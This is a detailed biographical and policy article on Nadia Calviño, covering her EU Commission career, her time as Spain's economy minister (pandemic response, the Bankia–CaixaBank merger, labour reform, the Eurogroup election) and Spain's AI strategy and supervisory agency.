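# Nadia Calviño: from European Commission official to Spanish minister and president of the European Investment Bank

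## Training and career as a civil servant in Madrid and Brussels, 1991–2018

Nadia Calviño, a Spanish economist and lawyer born in A Coruña in 1968, has headed the European Investment Bank since January 2024. She was a career official for twelve years at the economy ministry in Madrid and then for almost twelve at the European Commission in Brussels, before serving as Spain's economy minister for five and a half years. The dates below come from the curriculum vitae the bank published as she took over, *Nadia Calviño* (2024), and, for her most recent posts, from the European Commission's *Nadia Calviño*.

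| Years | Office |
|---|---|
| 1994–2004 | Economist and competition official, Spanish economy ministry |
| May 2004 – Sept 2006 | Director-general for competition, same ministry |
| Sept 2006 – Nov 2010 | Deputy director-general for mergers and antitrust, European Commission |
| Nov 2010 – May 2014 | Deputy director-general for financial regulation, European Commission |
| May 2014 – June 2018 | Director-General for Budget, European Commission |
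| June 2018 – Dec 2023 | Economy minister of Spain; also a deputy prime minister from January 2020 |
| 2022–2023 | Chair of the International Monetary Fund's ministerial committee |
| Since Jan 2024 | President of the European Investment Bank |

Several EU bodies recur in Calviño's career. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, polices competition and manages the budget. Commissioners, one from each member state, lead it politically and take its formal decisions together. The directorates-general are permanent departments that work under the commissioners, each headed by an official called the director-general. In the Council of ministers, the national ministers for a given subject pass laws and budgets jointly with the European Parliament. Finance ministers of the countries that use the euro also meet informally as the Eurogroup. The European Investment Bank (EIB), a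 separate institution owned by the member states, borrows on the markets and lends to projects.

### An economist of the state

Calviño graduated in economics from the Complutense University of Madrid in 1991 and taught economic policy and the Spanish financial system there until 1994. That year she joined the *Técnicos Comerciales y Economistas del Estado*, a senior branch of the Spanish civil service that specialises in economic policy and trade. Members enter by competitive examination and hold their rank for life, so they can work for governments of either party, as Calviño did. She rose through the ministry mostly under the conservative Partido Popular and became director-general in May 2004, weeks after the Socialists returned to power.

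Her posts alternated between forecasting and competition law. She began in the unit that analysed the labour market and prices, then handled antitrust cases from 1996 to 1998. She went back to macroeconomic forecasting for a year before running the private office of the trade and foreign investment department. From July 2000 she headed the competition department's legal service, and she then spent three years in charge of merger cases. She completed a law degree in 2001 at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university.

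The competition system that Calviño took over in 2004 dated from 1989. The ministry's department investigated cases, and a separate tribunal ruled on them. EU law had just changed, leaving national authorities to apply the EU's own competition rules in far more cases. In December 2004 the government issued a decree, published in the official gazette (BOE) as *Real Decreto 2295/2004* (2004), that specified which Spanish bodies would do this. The larger overhaul came with a law in July 2007, ten months after Calviño had moved to Brussels. In BOE's *Real Decreto 331/2008* (2008), the government called that law a substantial reform.

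### Mergers and antitrust, 2006–2010

The Commission appointed Calviño on 19 July 2006 to develop its merger policy (Agence Europe, 2006). She was 37 and, according to PYMNTS, the youngest person ever to hold the rank.

A deputy director-general manages several directorates "under the guidance of the Director-General", as the European Commission (2007) put it when filling a similar post in another department. In merger control, this means supervising the teams that investigate a deal, deciding what the department will recommend, and drafting guidelines that let companies predict the outcome. The commissioner decides whether to take the recommendation forward, and in contested cases the commissioners together adopt the decision that binds the companies.

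She spent much of her first two years on guidelines. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2007* (2008) lists guidelines on mergers between firms that do not compete directly, and a notice that replaced four older texts on which mergers fall under the Commission's jurisdiction. In October 2008 the Commission published its *Commission notice on remedies acceptable under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), on the concessions that companies can offer to win approval. Most of the Commission's practical power over mergers lies in these remedies, because it rarely prohibits a deal. According to vLex's *New EC Guidance On Merger Remedies*, it had prohibited 20 mergers in 18 years, while companies had abandoned about 120 more.

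When Oracle sought to buy Sun Microsystems, another American technology company, for $7.4 billion, Calviño supervised the part of the department that handled the case, but others faced the political consequences and signed the final decision. Oracle notified the deal on 30 July 2009, and the Commission opened an in-depth inquiry on 3 September, according to the European Commission's *Rapport final dans l'affaire Oracle/Sun Microsystems*. The Commission was worried that Oracle would gain too much control of the database market. Fifty-nine US senators wrote to the competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, to ask for a faster decision, and Kroes publicly told them to stop interfering, according to AP's *EU antitrust chief slams senators on Oracle deal* (2009). National experts reviewed a draft decision on 11 January 2010, and the Commission cleared the deal ten days later.

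In early 2010 Calviño defended the Commission's response to the financial crisis in *Maintaining the red lines in European competition policy*, an article in a lawyers' magazine. She wrote that the Commission had relaxed its procedures but kept its principles. It had let some companies complete mergers before clearance, which the rules normally forbid, and had given others more time to sell businesses they had promised to shed. It had approved some state aid within 24 hours of notification. Banks would be rescued first and then have to show they could survive without public money, so that Europe would not end up with "zombie banks" unable to lend. She gives no count of cases, but the article shows a preference for quick exceptions with conditions attached.

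### Financial regulation after the banking crisis, 2010–2014

In November 2010 she moved to the internal market department to take charge of financial services, days after the European Commission (2010) announced transfers under its policy of rotating senior staff. Her task under Commissioner Michel Barnier was to turn the commitments that G20 governments had made after the crash into EU law.

The best record of how Calviño saw her job is a talk she gave in Washington on 29 January 2014, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Sound and Resilient Financial Markets* (2014). She held up Barnier's colour-coded chart of pending laws, on which yellow marked proposals the Commission had made, and said, "My aim in life, of course, is to turn all this into green." Much of this legislation was close to adoption. In December 2013 Parliament and Council had agreed on common rules for winding up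 failing banks, including "bail-in", under which a bank's shareholders and creditors bear losses before taxpayers do. In January they had also agreed on new rules for securities markets.

The Commission proposed the last big piece that same day, a regulation on the structure of the largest banks. It followed up the work of an expert group under Erkki Liikanen, which had recommended reforms in October 2012. Calviño explained that one part would ban proprietary trading, meaning bets that a bank makes with its own money, though it defined this more narrowly than the American Volcker rule. The other part would set criteria by which supervisors could make a bank split off further trading activities, with 2018 as the target. The aim was to stop banks from gambling under the implicit public guarantee that comes with taking deposits.

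She warned that a deal before the May 2014 elections would be "quite heroic". Parliament and Council never agreed on a text, and the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2018 work programme. A deputy director-general can shape a proposal and the evidence behind it, but the commissioners decide whether to put it forward, and ministers and members of Parliament then decide whether it becomes law.

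Calviño also wanted the transatlantic trade talks then under way to produce a permanent framework for cooperation with American regulators. She cited a recent dispute over derivatives rules, in which she said the American side had addressed European objections only at four in the morning and under market pressure. She said Europe did not like to work that way. The US government opposed the idea, arguing among other things that it would slow work already in progress elsewhere.

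### Director-General for Budget, 2014–2018

In May 2014 Calviño became head of the European Commission's budget department, the first department she had led in Brussels. It had five directorates and almost 450 staff, and covered financial programming, annual budgets, accounting and the financial rules, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Nadia Calviño*. The EU budget is small, at around 1% of the EU's national income and 2% of its public spending, according to the European Commission's *2015 annual management and performance report for the EU budget* (2016). Unlike national budgets, it could not run a deficit.

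A seven-year framework, which all the national governments must approve, sets yearly ceilings on the EU's commitments, which are legal promises to fund something, and on its payments, which are the cash it pays out. Invoices for a motorway or a training scheme can arrive years after the EU commits the money, so a large stock of unpaid commitments is normal. Problems begin when invoices arrive faster than the payment ceiling allows the EU to pay them. Governments had settled the 2014–2020 framework before Calviño arrived, and it cut the payment ceiling for 2014 by €8 billion.

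The Commission drafts a budget each year within the ceilings. The European Commission's *Statement of Estimates of the Commission for 2015* (2014), published in June 2014, put Calviño's first at about €145 billion in commitments and €142 billion in payments. The Council finished its reading on 2 September and refused the amendments that Parliament voted on 22 October. A conciliation committee met for the 21 days that the treaty allows but failed on 17 November (European Commission, 2014), and the sides reached a deal only in December. The Commission mediates in these meetings and supplies figures. People in the room told Valero, in *European Commission’s Budget Chief Is Spain’s New Economy Minister*, that Calviño was still steering the discussion at 3.50 in the morning, when everyone else was tiring.

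The sticking point was unpaid bills. Most of them came from cohesion policy, the EU's grants to regions, for which member states spend first and claim the money back. The Commission's own analysis, annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Payment plan 2015-2016* (2015), traces the pile at each year's end:

| End of year | Unpaid cohesion claims, 2007–2013 programmes |
|---|---|
| 2011 | €11 billion |
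| 2012 | €16 billion |
| 2013 | €23.4 billion |
| 2014 | €24.7 billion |

Spending under the programmes had started slowly and then sped up to meet deadlines, so claims peaked at €61 billion in 2013, just before the payment ceiling fell. The Commission judged about half of the backlog "abnormal", meaning that it came from a shortage of authorised cash rather than the usual December rush of claims. It made the available money last longer by cutting advance payments, delaying new calls for projects and using the full legal time to pay. Interest on late payments still rose fivefold in 2014, though only to €3 million. The shortage harmed recipients more, as some had to postpone projects or cover more of the expense themselves.

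Parliament made its approval of the 2015 budget conditional on a plan to clear the backlog of unpaid bills, EU Reporter reported. Of the €39.5 billion available in 2015 for the old programmes, €24.7 billion would go on bills already waiting. That left about €15 billion for some €35 billion of new claims, so roughly €20 billion would roll over into 2016. Only another €3.5 billion of claims was due that year, so a budget of €21.5 billion would reduce the backlog to about €2 billion.

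The new claims were so low partly because the Commission could legally pay no more than 95% of a programme's money before formally closing it, which would happen between 2017 and 2019. Member states expected to submit €48 billion of claims in 2015 and €18 billion in 2016, far more than the amounts counted as payable. Bruxelles2 (2016) called the plan random and risky, and accused the EU of cheating to make reality match its no-deficit rule.

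The plan achieved its stated aim. In September 2016 the budget commissioner, Kristalina Georgieva, declared the problem "solved", according to Agence Europe's *Commission says late payment problem has been solved*. Cohesion spending was also running €4.5 billion below the previous year's because the new programmes were late, according to the same report. It is unclear how much Calviño contributed to the result. Her department produced the forecasts, and she defended the plan before regional politicians, according to the Committee of the Regions' *COTER BUDG commissions rapporteurs discuss EU budget 2015*. But Parliament had demanded the plan, Georgieva presented it, and Parliament and Council provided the extra money: €11.6 billion in 2013, before Calviño took the job, and €3.5 billion in 2014. The Commission itself wrote that the backlog would "automatically decrease" as the old programmes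 closed. A less visible innovation, a system of rolling payment forecasts meant to give early warning of the next backlog, is the one most likely to have been her department's own work.

The last stage is audit. Each director-general signs a yearly statement of assurance about the money their department handled. Agence Europe reported that for 2014 the Commission put the amount at risk of error at €3.6 to €5 billion out of €142.4 billion, or 2.5 to 3.5%, and expected to correct about €2.7 billion of errors later. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, makes its own estimate by testing a sample of payments. In its annual reports, it put the error rate at 4.4% for 2014, 3.8% for 2015, 3.1% for 2016 and 2.4% for 2017. An error is a payment that broke the rules, for example because a cost was ineligible or a tender was faulty, and need not involve fraud. The Court treats a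 rate below 2% as tolerable. Parliament then votes on whether to grant discharge, its formal approval of how the Commission spent the money. It did so for the 2015 budget in 2017.

The fall of almost half in the error rate during Calviño's tenure should not be read as a personal success, because national and regional authorities handle most of the money. Inside the Commission, 49 services each report and sign for their own share, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission management report stresses accountability, best use of taxpayers’ money*. The budget department drafts the financial rules and keeps the accounts. Clearer rules probably prevent some mistakes, but the department does not check the invoices for local projects such as roads.

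Her last large project was the EU's next seven-year budget framework. On 2 May 2018 the Commission proposed €1,135 billion in commitments for 2021–2027, in 2018 prices, or 1.11% of the national income of the 27 countries that would remain after Britain left. The budget had to cover more priorities without one of its largest contributors. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, and the budget commissioner, Günther Oettinger, were responsible for the political choices about the total and its division, while Calviño's department did the costing. Governments later settled on €1,074 billion and added a temporary recovery fund of €750 billion that was not in the 2018 proposal, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)272* (2024). Calviño took no part in those talks as an EU official because she had left in June 2018 to become economy minister in Madrid.

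## Economy minister of Spain, 2018–2023, and the lost Eurogroup election

Pedro Sánchez, the leader of the Spanish Socialists, became prime minister in early June 2018, after parliament removed the conservative Mariano Rajoy in a vote of no confidence. His party held only 84 of the 350 seats in the lower house, and markets were unsettled. Sánchez promised to keep Rajoy's budget for the year and to respect Spain's deficit commitments to the EU. He chose Calviño, the Commission's budget chief, as economy minister, a further signal to Brussels and investors, Valero reported. She belonged to no party. A Commission spokeswoman called the move "good news for Spain and for the European Union", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Top EU budget official to become Spain’s economy minister* (2018).

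Calviño's job was narrower than that of a finance minister in most countries, because another minister, María Jesús Montero, handled taxes and the national budget. Calviño was responsible for economic forecasts, structural reforms, banking policy and the sale of government debt, and she represented Spain among the EU's finance ministers.

In January 2020 Sánchez formed Spain's first coalition government since the 1930s, with Unidas Podemos, a left-wing alliance led by Pablo Iglesias. Calviño became third deputy prime minister and also took on digital policy. She became second deputy in March 2021, when Iglesias left the government, and first deputy in July 2021, when Carmen Calvo left. Her official biography, La Moncloa's *First Vice-President of the Government of Spain*, gives these dates. The promotions gave her no new department but kept her ranked above Yolanda Díaz, the labour minister,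 who succeeded Iglesias as the senior Unidas Podemos figure in the cabinet.

### The pandemic package and European debt

On 17 March 2020, three days after declaring a state of emergency, the government announced measures worth €200 billion, close to 20% of GDP, though it would spend far less than that. About €83 billion was private money, mainly from banks, according to The Corner's *Spain Commits 20% Of Its GDP*. The public part was €117 billion, of which €100 billion was for loan guarantees, according to La Moncloa's *Government to mobilise up to 200 billion euros, almost 20% of GDP* (2020). Under a guarantee, a bank lends its own money and the state covers most of the loss if the borrower fails to repay, so the cost to taxpayers depends on how many firms default.

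Guarantees were quick to arrange and kept cash flowing to firms that had suddenly lost their customers, but these firms came out of the lockdown with more debt. A year later the government added €7 billion of direct aid for companies and the self-employed.

The other main measure was a furlough scheme, ERTE. Employers could suspend workers' contracts instead of dismissing them, and the state paid those workers unemployment benefit even if they had not contributed for long enough to qualify. Employment fell by about 3% in 2020, while output fell by almost 11%. Much of the gap arose because statisticians count most furloughed workers as employed, but most of those workers returned to their jobs.

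Spain entered the pandemic with public debt at about 98% of GDP, and Calviño wanted European countries to share part of the cost. She first supported eurobonds, which the euro countries would issue and guarantee together, but northern governments refused. She then argued for credit from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, without the austerity programmes that had come with its loans during the debt crisis. The Eurogroup agreed to this on 9 April 2020, on the sole condition that countries spend the money on pandemic-related health costs. The credit line was part of a package of roughly €500 billion, which also included guarantees from the European Investment Bank and loans for furlough schemes. No country used the health credit line, but Spain borrowed €21 billion for furloughs.

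Ten days later the Spanish government circulated *Spain’s non-paper on a European recovery strategy* (2020), an informal proposal for ministers to discuss. Its main argument was that even cheap loans would add to national debts. Spain therefore proposed a fund of €1 to €1.5 trillion that would give countries grants according to the damage they had suffered, measured by indicators such as lost output and unemployment. The EU would raise the money through perpetual debt, paying interest indefinitely without having to repay the principal. At an interest rate of 1%, €1.5 trillion would cost €15 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the EU's annual budget, and Spain wanted new European taxes to cover as much of this as possible.

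Calviño presented the plan to other finance ministers, and Sánchez took it to the EU's leaders on 23 April. The Corner's *Spain Proposes A Fund Linked To The European Budget* describes it as a middle way between the €500 billion fund that France was discussing and the joint "coronabonds" that Italy wanted. For northern governments, it still meant large transfers financed by debt with no end date.

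In July 2020 EU leaders agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund. A little over half of it was grants, and the debt had to be repaid by 2058. Spain got common borrowing, grants and a link to the EU budget, but the fund was smaller than it had asked for and the debt was not perpetual. Crespo Ruiz del Elvira (2020), in *Reflections on the Spanish Recovery Plan*, described the result as eurobonds "though not with that name". Calviño cannot take sole credit for it. The decisive step was probably a joint proposal by France and Germany in May, because Germany had until then opposed common debt of this kind.

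### The recovery plan

Spain's share was about €140 billion, split roughly equally between grants and loans. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The challenge for Spain to use the EU’s pandemic recovery fund wisely* pointed out that this was more than the whole Marshall Plan in today's money. The institute urged the government to invest in skills, because Spain already had excellent railways and roads. To get the money, each government wrote a plan of reforms and investments with dated milestones, and the Commission paid in instalments after checking that the milestones had been met. Calviño's ministry led the work on Spain's plan, which gave her influence over other ministries' reforms.

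By the end of 2023 Spain had received €37 billion in grants from the EU, which had also approved a larger plan worth €163 billion. The money took longer to reach companies. In February 2023 members of the European Parliament's budgetary control committee visited Madrid and complained that they could not trace who finally received it.

The deadlines also caused friction inside the cabinet. In late 2023 Calviño and Díaz argued over changes to unemployment assistance that were a condition for a €10 billion payment. Crónica Económica reported that the two ministries reached a deal with great difficulty, and that Díaz later said the deadline had left no time to negotiate with unions and employers. Parliament rejected the decree in January 2024, days after Calviño left, with Podemos voting against it.

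### The merger of Bankia and CaixaBank

In 2012 Spain had put more than €24 billion into Bankia, a failing lender, and in 2020 it still owned almost 62% of the bank. It had recovered only €3.3 billion, through two share sales and dividends. In September 2020 Bankia and CaixaBank, a larger private bank, announced that they were negotiating a merger. The merger would leave the state with 16.1% of the country's largest domestic bank.

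Calviño defended the deal before a parliamentary committee on 9 December, arguing that it was good for Bankia's shareholders (Congreso de los Diputados, 2020). CaixaBank was paying 20% more than Bankia's market price on the day of the announcement. Advisers to the state's bank rescue fund had compared the merger with leaving Bankia independent, having it buy a smaller bank, or selling it to another Spanish bank or a foreign one, and concluded that CaixaBank's offer created the most value. Their most cautious estimate of the gain for Bankia's shareholders was 45% of its previous market value. She also argued that a larger and more liquid bank would make it easier for the state to sell its shares later.

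Unidas Podemos opposed the merger. Iglesias called it a privatisation and complained that Calviño had not told her coalition partners about the talks. His party wanted the new bank to repay the bailout, according to The Nomad Today. In the committee, its deputy Txema Guijarro accepted that the chances of recovering the money had improved, but he compared the change to going from throwing stones at the moon to shooting arrows at it. He also warned that a more concentrated industry would charge higher fees. Other parties were mostly in favour but asked about rural branches and the expected loss of some 8,000 jobs. María Muñoz of the liberal party Ciudadanos put the state's stake at about €2.3 billion, less than a tenth of what the rescue had cost.

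The critics were right about some of the side effects. In June 2025 the government, still under Sánchez, cited the merger as a reason to restrict another bank takeover. According to Ara's *The State acknowledges that the CaixaBank-Bankia merger reduced financing for SMEs* (2025), the government said that lending to small firms had fallen substantially in the years after the merger, and that employment at the two banks was 14% lower after one year, twice the usual annual reduction. The deal worked out better for the state as a shareholder. CaixaBank's share price had more than tripled by then, helped by higher interest rates, although the state's stake was still worth far less than the original rescue had cost.

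### The labour reform

In 2012 Rajoy's government passed a law that made dismissals cheaper and let companies pay less than the wages agreed for their sector. In their coalition agreement, the Socialists and Unidas Podemos promised to repeal it. In May 2020 they signed a pact with EH Bildu, a Basque separatist party, to do so in full. The next day Calviño called it "absurd and counterproductive" to open that debate in the middle of the pandemic, according to MiraCorredor's *La vicepresidenta Nadia Calviño para los pasos a Iglesias*.

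The dispute resumed in October 2021, when Calviño asked to take part in the talks that Díaz was leading with unions and employers. Podemos accused her of intrusion, and Díaz said that part of the government wanted to "maintain the status quo". The Local's *Tensions in Spain’s coalition government flare up over labour reform* (2021) describes how business groups, which had complained of Díaz's "Marxist" approach, supported Calviño. The timing also favoured Calviño because Spain had promised the Commission a reform by 31 December, and the government wanted employers to sign it.

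On 2 November Sánchez met both ministers and agreed on the wording. El Mirón de Soria's *PSOE y Podemos pactan "derogar" la reforma laboral* reported that the government would "repeal" the 2012 law on the terms of the coalition agreement and of the recovery plan. The two documents set different terms, so each side could claim to have won. The same day María José Heredia, a Partido Popular senator, asked Díaz whether the government meant a full repeal, a "modernisation" or the four points that Calviño had outlined at a G20 summit (Partido Popular, 2021).

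Unions and employers both signed the final text in December. Branco, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Employment Protection and Collective Bargaining Reforms after Austerity*, compare it with the earlier law:

| Rule | 2012 law | 2021 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for unfair dismissal | 33 days' wages per year worked | Unchanged |
| Temporary contracts | Several types, including one for a specific project | Only for peaks in activity or to replace an absent worker |
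| Right to a permanent contract | After 24 months of work within 30 | After 18 months within 24 |
| Basic pay | Company agreement prevails | Sector agreement prevails |
| Expired collective agreements | Lapse after a year | Stay in force until replaced |

Calviño's influence is easiest to see in what the reform did not change. People involved in the talks told Branco and colleagues that she had resisted the labour ministry's more radical proposals, especially the limits on temporary contracts. The final law does not cap the share of temporary workers in a company, and it left dismissal costs unchanged. But employers had also rejected a cap, and their agreement depended on such concessions, so it is unclear how much of this was due to her.

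EsadeEcPol's *La nueva reforma laboral* (2022), an analysis by a Spanish policy centre, called the reform a compromise between repealing the 2012 labour law and keeping it. Fernández (2022), in *Political assessment of the failed repeal of labour law*, criticised the reform from the left for taking the 2012 law as its starting point. The Partido Popular said the government had acted only because European courts and the recovery fund had forced it to, and broke with the main employers' organisation for signing up to the reform. Several of the government's usual allies also refused to support it. Parliament approved the decree on 3 February 2022 by a single vote, and only because a Partido Popular deputy pressed the wrong button.

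The share of employees on temporary contracts then fell from 25.6% at the end of 2021 to 15.1% at the end of 2025, according to Ara's *Yolanda Díaz, the minister of the turning point in the labor market*. Spain had long had one of the highest rates in Europe. Some of the drop is less meaningful than it seems, because many seasonal workers moved to permanent contracts that still leave them without work or pay for part of the year.

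### The economic record in figures

The figures below come from Spain's national statistics institute and the Bank of Spain. Growth and debt ratios are based on the 2024 revision of the national accounts.

| Year | GDP growth | People in work, fourth quarter | Unemployment, fourth quarter | Average inflation | Public debt, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.4% | 19.6 million | 14.5% | 1.7% | about 100% |
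| 2019 | 2.0% | 20.0 million | 13.8% | 0.7% | 98% |
| 2020 | −10.9% | 19.3 million | 16.1% | −0.3% | 119% |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 20.2 million | 13.3% | 3.1% | 116% |
| 2022 | 6.2% | 20.5 million | 12.9% | 8.4% | 109% |
| 2023 | 2.7% | 21.2 million | 11.8% | 3.5% | 105% |

Employment is the strongest part of this record. Spain had about 1.7 million more people in work at the end of 2023 than five years earlier, although its unemployment rate was still the highest in the EU. The Partido Popular objected that the monthly count of registered jobseekers leaves out seasonal workers on permanent contracts who are between jobs. This does not affect the figures above, which come from a household survey that counts anyone without work who is looking for it as unemployed.

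Growth was less impressive than the rates for 2021 and 2022 suggest. Spain's economy shrank more than any other in the EU in 2020, and output in 2023 was just under 4% higher than in 2019. Employment grew by about 6% over the same period, so output per worker fell.

Critics on the right focused on debt and the cost of living. Debt fell as a share of GDP after 2020, mainly because output recovered and prices rose, but it grew by more than €350 billion between 2018 and 2023. Consumer prices were about 15% higher in 2023 than in 2019, though inflation in 2023 was lower in Spain than in the euro area. On the left, Díaz called in 2022 for limits on the price of basic foods, but the government cut VAT on them instead.

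### The Eurogroup election of 9 July 2020

The president of the Eurogroup chairs its meetings, sets the agenda and speaks for the ministers in public, and serves a term of two and a half years. In June 2020 Mário Centeno of Portugal announced that he would not seek a second term. Three ministers stood to replace him: Calviño, Paschal Donohoe of Ireland and Pierre Gramegna of Luxembourg. Calviño was the favourite and would have been the first woman in the post. Germany, France and Italy backed her.

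Each of the 19 countries had one vote, whatever its size, and a candidate needed ten to win. Calviño's supporters accounted for more than 75% of the euro area's GDP, according to Bion in *Paschal Donohoe is new President of euro-area Finance Ministers*, but the four largest economies had only four votes.

The ministers voted in secret by videoconference. Nobody reached ten votes in the first round, Gramegna withdrew, and Donohoe won the second. The official record gives only the winner, and the tallies were never made public, as DW's *Ireland's Paschal Donohoe voted new chief of Eurogroup* (2020) noted. Press accounts of the numbers differ. The most common version is this:

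| Candidate | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia Calviño | 9 | 9 |
| Paschal Donohoe | 5 | 10 |
| Pierre Gramegna | 5 | Withdrew |

If these numbers are right, Calviño was one vote short in the first round and gained no votes when Gramegna's five supporters had to choose again. According to Barrett, a specialist in euro-area law at University College Dublin, she said afterwards that at least one country had broken a promise to vote for her, though others dispute this.

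Barrett gives several reasons for the result. Donohoe's party belonged to the centre-right European People's Party, as did those of many other ministers, and this brought him more than half of the votes he needed. Ireland had also joined the "new Hanseatic League", a group of mostly northern countries that favoured strict budgets. In 2018 Calviño had dismissed the group as "small countries with small weight", which hurt her in an election where small countries had most of the votes. Her support for perpetual debt and more risk-sharing made northern governments even warier of her. Southern governments could accept Donohoe more easily than a typical northern candidate because Ireland had supported common borrowing during the pandemic.

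Small countries also wanted to check the power of the large ones. Austria's finance minister, Gernot Blümel, said the group needed "an understanding for the positions of small and medium-sized economies" (The Irish Times, *This charming man*). Spaniards already held two senior EU posts, with Josep Borrell as foreign policy chief and Luis de Guindos as vice-president of the European Central Bank. Barrett doubts that Germany, France and Italy put real pressure on anyone to support Calviño.

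With Calviño's defeat, Spain lost influence over the Eurogroup's agenda, but there was little measurable effect. EU leaders, not the Eurogroup, made the main decisions about the recovery fund, which they agreed on twelve days after the vote.

### Two roles at the International Monetary Fund

Calviño had already lost one international contest in the summer of 2019, when she was one of five contenders to be the EU's candidate to lead the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The winner needed the support of 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, according to Guarascio's *EU to choose between Dijsselbloem, Georgieva, for IMF; Rehn quits* (2019). Calviño withdrew on 2 August after the first round, and the Spanish government said it wanted to help Europe agree on a single name. Kristalina Georgieva, Calviño's former commissioner in Brussels, won the support of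 56% of the states, but they represented only 55% of the population, according to BNT's *Bulgarian Kristalina Georgieva selected as EU’s candidate for IMF head* (2019). Although she fell short of the threshold, she became the candidate and then head of the IMF.

Calviño worked with her again from January 2022, as chair of the International Monetary and Financial Committee. The committee's 24 members are finance ministers and central bank governors who advise the IMF on its main policies and normally meet twice a year. Calviño took over the last two years of Magdalena Andersson's term after Andersson became prime minister of Sweden (IMF, 2021). The chair cannot impose a decision and has to find wording that every member will accept.

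At Calviño's first meeting as chair of the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), in April 2022, Russia blocked language condemning its invasion of Ukraine, so she issued a statement in her own name instead of the usual joint communiqué. She told reporters repeatedly that "one member country broke away", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair statement analysis* (2022). The group, which campaigns for changes at the IMF, also criticised the statement for offering few new ideas on debt relief or on giving poorer countries more say. None of the four regular meetings she chaired produced a communiqué.

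In October 2023, the IMF's members promised to finish a review of quotas by 15 December, Reuters reported. Quotas are the contributions that largely determine each country's votes and access to loans. The members met the deadline and agreed to raise quotas by 50%. They left countries' relative shares unchanged and put off proposals for changing them until June 2025.

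## Spain's AI strategy, supervisory agency and test programme under Calviño, 2020–2023

When Sánchez formed his coalition in January 2020, he renamed Calviño's department the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation. It already covered telecommunications, and it gained a secretariat of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence. Carme Artigas, co-founder of a data company that Telefónica had bought, ran the secretariat until the end of 2023 as secretary of state, the rank just below minister. Calviño answered for AI policy in the cabinet and proposed the decrees on it, while Artigas's office designed the programmes and worked with companies and researchers.

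They started a funded national strategy, a supervisory agency, and a programme in which companies could try out the EU's coming AI rules. All three ran late, and the agency and the test programme produced most of their results after Calviño left.

### The national AI strategy

Sánchez presented the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA) on 2 December 2020. Calviño attended with two other ministers, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez presents National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020). Sánchez predicted that AI would transform the Spanish job market and that "the number of jobs will increase".

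The strategy had 30 measures under six headings. The government promised €600 million of public investment for 2021–2023, mostly from the EU-funded recovery plan. A separate venture capital fund, Next Tech, would combine public and private money to invest in technology companies.

In May 2023 the Spanish government reviewed progress on its national AI strategy in *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. The table adds up the budgets that the report lists under each heading.

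| Heading | Main programmes | Budget | Status in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Five large R&D projects, a research network, a neurotechnology centre | €152 million | Only the R&D projects (€50 million) awarded |
| Skills and talent | University chairs, training, grants for researchers | €65 million | One chair (€1.4 million) awarded |
| Data and computing | A quantum computer, language technology | €89 million | Quantum computer (€22 million) and some language projects funded |
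| Companies | Grants to firms, regional projects, energy-efficient AI | €234 million | Grants to firms (€105 million) awarded |
| Public administration | Virtual assistants, fraud detection, an innovation laboratory | €100 million | In development |
| Ethics and regulation | The test programme and a voluntary quality seal | €4 million | In preparation |

The listed total is €644 million, including money from other parts of the recovery plan. The government put the strategy's own budget at just over €500 million. It now counted 20 measures instead of 30. It had clearly awarded about €190 million, or 30% of the listed total. It described the strategy as halfway through, although 29 of the 36 months had passed.

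The grants to companies moved fastest, going to 217 firms, 69% of them small or medium-sized. Just over half of the proposals came from outside the technology sector. The five R&D projects, in farming, health and energy, brought together 78 organisations from 22 provinces. University programmes were slower. Universities and companies submitted 133 expressions of interest in AI chairs in spring 2022, but the ministry did not open the call for grants until that November. It was still preparing the €32 million research network in May 2023.

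The government was most optimistic about language technology. Six months after ChatGPT appeared, the report said Spain's plan for this technology put the country in a "privileged situation" on large language models. But the biggest item in that plan, €43 million for collections of Spanish text and openly available models, was still being defined and going through paperwork. The report counts grants and participants but has no figures on what the projects achieved, so it cannot show whether the strategy made Spanish companies more productive.

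### The supervisory agency

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and sets requirements, such as human oversight, for high-risk systems like those that rank job applicants or assess credit. Each member state would need a national supervisor. Spain wanted to be the first to have one, and its 2022 budget authorised the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) and gave it €5 million to start (esmartcity.es, 2022).

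The government chose where AESIA would be based before it created the agency. It had just adopted a procedure for locating state bodies outside Madrid, and AESIA was the first body to which it was applied. On 13 September 2022 the cabinet opened a competition, and 16 cities applied. BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022) sets out the process and the reasons for the result. Artigas's office assessed the bids and placed A Coruña, Alicante and Granada in its top category. On 5 December a commission of nine ministers and a secretary of state recommended A Coruña, unanimously according to esmartcity.es (2022), and the cabinet approved the choice the same day.

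A Coruña is Calviño's birthplace, and she had a role at every stage. She and the minister for territorial policy proposed both the competition and the final decision, her ministry assessed the bids, and her post carried a seat on the commission. The decision was nonetheless a collective one, and the government published its reasons:

| Criterion | What the commission noted about A Coruña |
|---|---|
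| Building | 1,961 square metres, almost five times the minimum |
| Universities | 74 AI projects at the local university since 2012, and a new degree in AI |
| Companies | 103 technology firms working with AI |
| Regional balance | Fewer state bodies in Galicia than its population would justify; income per person of €11,453, against €12,269 nationally |
| Unemployment | 10.9%, below the national 12.7%, which counted against the city |
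| Depopulation | Rated excellent, on figures for the whole of Galicia |

Some of these judgements were generous. The evidence on depopulation was largely about ageing villages, but the agency would be in one of the region's biggest cities. The commission also acknowledged that the bid included no commitment on the financial costs of the move and no detailed forecast of the agency's economic impact. Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022) mentions 92 companies and other organisations supporting the bid.

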